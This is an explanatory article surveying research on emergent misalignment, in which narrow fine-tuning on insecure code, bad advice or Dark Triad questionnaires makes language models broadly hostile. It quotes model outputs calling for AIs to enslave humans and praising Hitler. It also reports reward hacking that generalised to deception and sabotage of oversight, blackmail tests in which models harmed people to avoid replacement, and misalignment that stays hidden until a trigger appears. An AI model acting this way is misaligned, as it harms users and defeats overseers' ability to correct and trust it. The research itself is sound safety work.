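In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that language models became hostile to people after learning to write insecure programs. They named the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour in a model after training on a narrow task that did not ask for it. An expanded version of their study appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Nobody had rewarded these models for hostility, unlike in the GPT-2 bug, where the reversed reward directly favoured offensive text.

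### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on examples they chose. In each of about 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with Python code, and the answer contained a security flaw without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

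Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) quotes an answer in which the model called AIs inherently superior and said they should enslave humans and rule the world. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes other answers in which the model called Hitler or Stalin inspiring, admired fictional AIs that turn against humanity, or gave advice that could have killed the user. According to Evans, GPT-4o gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time after the training and never before it.

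Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. A model trained on the same requests with secure code showed no misalignment. A second model was trained on the same insecure code as in the main experiment, but the users in its training data asked for that code for educational purposes. It showed no misalignment either, so the insecure code alone could not have caused the effect. The number of examples also mattered, as The Decoder reports that models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment.

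The insecure-code training seems to have done more than weaken the model's safeguards against harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned another model to accept such requests, and it produced harmful content in reply to innocent questions less often than the insecure-code model did.

Other groups have since reproduced the effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four openly available models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. They then asked each model eight unrelated questions, 30 times each. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for both alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excluded gibberish.

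| Model | Medical | Legal | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

The same models trained on good answers in these fields gave misaligned replies at most 0.4 per cent of the time.

### A villain learned from human writing

The leading explanation is that the training strengthened a malicious character the model could already imitate. Human writing contains many villains, and a model that predicts text has to learn how they talk. Someone who hides security flaws in other people's programs is probably not a nice person, so a model trained to do this may behave like such a person in other ways.

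An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose that one author in a thousand is malicious and hides a flaw in 90 per cent of programs, while ordinary authors leave an unmentioned flaw in 5 per cent. Each flawed program multiplies by 18 the odds that its author is malicious, so three of them raise the probability from 0.1 to 85 per cent. But if a user asks for insecure code to teach a class, a kind author will supply it as readily as a malicious one, so the same programs are no evidence of the author's character. Fine-tuning doesn't apply this formula, and it took thousands of examples instead of three, but the calculation shows why the reason for the request could matter so much when the code was the same.

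In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning on insecure code or on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, car maintenance and maths. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, then adjusted each one to see what it did.

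They called the most influential feature the "toxic persona". In ordinary text it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm, such as long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

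Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning. The training rewarded bad advice or insecure code but included no examples of how a villain talks, so the models had probably learned that before this training. Some of these models wrote in their reasoning that they were adopting a "bad boy" persona.

In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues described a simpler method, developed at Anthropic, for producing "persona vectors". The researchers instruct a model to be evil, then to be kind, and record the difference in its internal activity. That difference gives them a direction along which they can push the model or measure how far it has moved. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found narrow fine-tuning shifted models broadly along such directions, although Li and colleagues doubt that this explains the effect.

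Vetter and colleagues found similar results to OpenAI's in the four open models. Of the 126 features they selected as plausible causes, 25 produced misalignment when strengthened, while randomly chosen features almost never did. Strengthening the most effective one made Gemma 3 give misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent after fine-tuning. Most of the effective features involved pursuing power and control and treating ethics as an obstacle.

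Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web pages for text that activated these features, and found descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination, first-person accounts of abuse, and sarcastic blogs. The pages came from a public collection that may differ from the models' training data. Proving that such pages created the features would require training a model without those pages, which the researchers could not afford to do.

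Fine-tuning models on the pages themselves did not reliably make them misaligned. When it had a noticeable effect, it mostly made them incoherent. But training on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote, inspired by the same pages, raised Gemma 3's misalignment rate to 10.4 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent for questions and answers inspired by random pages. One interpretation is that a model learns the character of the villain from human writing, and fine-tuning then leads it to play that character as the assistant. Pages about a villain would not have this effect because they don't suggest that the assistant is the villain.

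### Learning to cheat

In ordinary development, reward hacking is a more realistic cause of ill will than training on insecure code, since nobody sells an assistant trained to hide security flaws. A model hacks its reward when it gets a high score by exploiting a weakness in how a task is marked, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Models can learn to do this by themselves during reinforcement learning.

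In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat in the kind of training used for commercial models could also lead to broad misalignment. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise concludes that recent evidence suggests the effects of reward hacking generalise widely.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found weaker effects. A model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems gave no malicious answers on their main test. But cheating led to more deception, made-up claims and sabotage of oversight, and the toxic persona feature became more active.

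In OpenAI's experiment, the cheating seems to have generalised to other kinds of dishonesty without much expressed ill will. An AI with that character would treat its overseers as obstacles, which is closer to indifference than to hostility. But Anthropic's finding suggests that learning to cheat can have wider effects, so it would be unsafe to assume that more general dishonesty is the only result.

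### Callousness, cruelty and deception

Psychologists use the term Dark Triad for three personality traits that tend to occur together (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for gain). Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, studied these traits in 318 people and then tried to produce them in language models. They fine-tuned eight versions of each of seven models, 56 in total, to answer personality questionnaires as an extremely dark or an extremely kind person would. The smallest training set contained only 36 items, and each answer just expressed strong agreement or disagreement with a statement.

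The change carried over to other tests. In moral dilemmas where neither moral rules nor the consequences would justify a harmful act, the original models endorsed the act 22 per cent of the time, and versions trained on all three dark traits endorsed it 44 per cent of the time. The trained versions also told more lies that benefited them at another player's expense, an average of 1.44 out of a possible three, compared with 1.03 for the original models.

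One questionnaire measured pleasure in other people's pain, the trait closest to spite. The average score fell from 4.64 in the original models to 2.39 in the Machiavellian versions, with lower scores meaning more pleasure. But the researchers had also trained the models on personality questionnaires, so this is a much smaller generalization than from training on Python code to advocating the enslavement of humanity. Lulla and colleagues also acknowledge that the models had become too prone to short answers to be of much general use.

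Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, changed the behaviour of Llama 3.3 70B without further training. They found three features in the model that distinguished dark answers from kind ones and strengthened those features. They ran each test five times. For comparison, they told the unaltered model to act as a deeply Machiavellian person. The scores below range from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Unaltered model | Features strengthened | Told to be Machiavellian |
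|---|---|---|---|
| Callousness | 1.77 | 3.73 | 5.00 |
| Enjoyment of others' suffering | 1.25 | 2.33 | 4.42 |
| Ability to read emotions | 3.92 | 3.50 | 4.27 |
| Dark choices in 12 scenarios | 1.38 | 2.15 | 4.83 |

Berg and Lulla report an effect of 10.62 standard deviations on the 12 scenarios, though the model's average score rose by less than one point on a five-point scale. The effect is so large in standard deviations because they compared it with the differences between five runs of one model, which gave nearly the same answers every time. In psychology, where 0.8 usually counts as large, the comparison is with the differences between people.

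Callousness, or disregard for what others feel, resembles indifference, while enjoying their suffering resembles spite. Strengthening the features raised both traits, but callousness rose nearly twice as much, and enjoyment of suffering stayed below the scale's midpoint. The altered model could still read emotions fairly well, as people with Dark Triad traits often can. An AI with this character could manipulate people competently without wanting them to suffer.

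The altered model was no more likely to let a colleague take the blame for its mistake or to hide a defect from someone buying a car. It also did not lie more often in a game where a false message would have earned it more. Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training may have protected honesty better than concern for others, so developers could make a model more callous without making it more deceptive.

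The game is weak evidence for this, because the model's messages did not change even when the researchers told it to be Machiavellian. The blame and car questions are better evidence, since the model's average of 4.83 under that instruction means it scored at least 3 on both. But these are only two questions, and the altered model did become more willing to leave a misunderstanding uncorrected when this benefited it, which many people would call deceptive. Lulla and colleagues also found an increase in lying, though with a different method and mostly different models.

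Some of the change may also have come from disturbing the model rather than making it darker. Berg and Lulla weakened the three features, which should have made the model kinder, but it then endorsed unjustified harm in 40 per cent of dilemmas, up from 20 per cent.

### Human vices and alien goals

MIRI compares a failed AI's goal to a lottery draw that could produce almost any goal. The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that a language model is more likely to take its goals from the characters in human writing. Nearly all of those characters care about other people in some way, even if they envy them or want to rule them, and hardly any want only paperclips. If a small amount of bad training moves a model from one character to another, the new character is much more likely to be a villain than a paperclip maximiser.

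This is a problem for the claim that a failed AI would be indifferent. Hostile characters are common in fiction, history and online arguments, even though hostile goals may be a tiny fraction of all possible goals. A villain also has a rough idea of what people fear, so a model playing one would not have to discover it.

However, much of what researchers classify as misaligned in these tests isn't hostility. Wang and colleagues count any answer that promotes illegal or unethical acts as misaligned. When a user needed money quickly, one of their models suggested robbing a bank, which is terrible advice but doesn't show a wish to hurt the user. Calls for AI to enslave humanity come closer to hostility, but an AI that wanted to enslave people might want their labour rather than their suffering.

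In the blackmail tests, the models harmed people to avoid replacement or protect a goal. The insecure-code model had nothing obvious to gain by praising human slavery, so its answer is harder to explain as a means to something else. But a person who says cruel things when it requires no sacrifice may be unwilling to sacrifice anything to act on them, and the model's answer required none.

The answers were also inconsistent. In a talk entitled *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans noted that the model sometimes gave normal answers. At a misalignment rate of 20 per cent, four answers in five were acceptable. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but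 still identified as aligned AI systems. Berg and Lulla found the reverse mismatch. When they strengthened features labelled with words such as "narcissistic", the model described itself as darker, but its choices in the 12 scenarios did not change.

Li and colleagues found that bad behaviour after fine-tuning depended on how closely a question resembled the training data, whereas a model with a stable villainous character should behave badly in most situations. They measured this resemblance inside the model before fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers became less evil as the questions moved further from the training examples, with an average correlation of −0.73. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut misalignment by about half.

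Researchers also tested whether a single "evil" direction causes the misalignment. One model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing the misalignment direction found in that model lowered the rate to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 per cent. If both kinds of training had strengthened the same character in the same way, removing either direction should have lowered the rate.

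Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a general evil persona. As further evidence, they report that models instructed to be evil showed almost no average correlation between evil answers and distance from the training data. But the correlation was −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another, so the average is less persuasive than it looks. Their results are also better evidence of where bad behaviour appears than of why it is malicious rather than, say, incompetent. A model might have learned a villainous persona that appears mainly in settings that resemble its training data. Even so, behaviour that depends this much on the wording of a question isn't much like a goal that an AI would pursue across the reachable universe.

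### Measurement and reversal

The measured rates also depend on the scoring. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored one set of answers with different judges and slightly different cut-offs, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on odd but harmless data. The misalignment rate was 5.9 per cent after training on unpopular aesthetic tastes and 4.5 per cent after training on toilet-themed material. Part of the effect may therefore come from any unusual training that disturbs a model's earlier habits. This is unlikely to explain rates of 20 or 30 per cent, especially when good advice in the same format produced almost no misalignment, but small effects should be interpreted with care. Many of the studies also rely on about 50 questions, and some on fewer than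 ten.

The basic finding has held up better than some of the explanations for it. In the Science Media Centre's *"Bad behaviour" begets "bad behaviour" in AI*, Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute called the *Nature* study's method sound and noted that the study had added robustness checks and other kinds of harmful training data.

Developers may be able to undo the effect with little training. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment rate fell to 0.1 per cent. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, though it did less to stop the model from writing insecure code. The hostility seems more like a habit than a deeply held goal if so little training can remove it.

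Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first found something similar in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen 2.5 14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice, and about 40 safe examples were enough to stop the misaligned answers. The model even stayed aligned when they trained it on risky advice again. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a second round of risky advice could make the model misaligned again. They tested only one model, so this doesn't overturn OpenAI's result, but it shows that a change in style can look like a change in values.

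A model may also remain misaligned after it seems to have been fixed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) warn that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. If the usual test questions lacked that trigger, a developer would see normal answers even if the model wasn't concealing anything on purpose.
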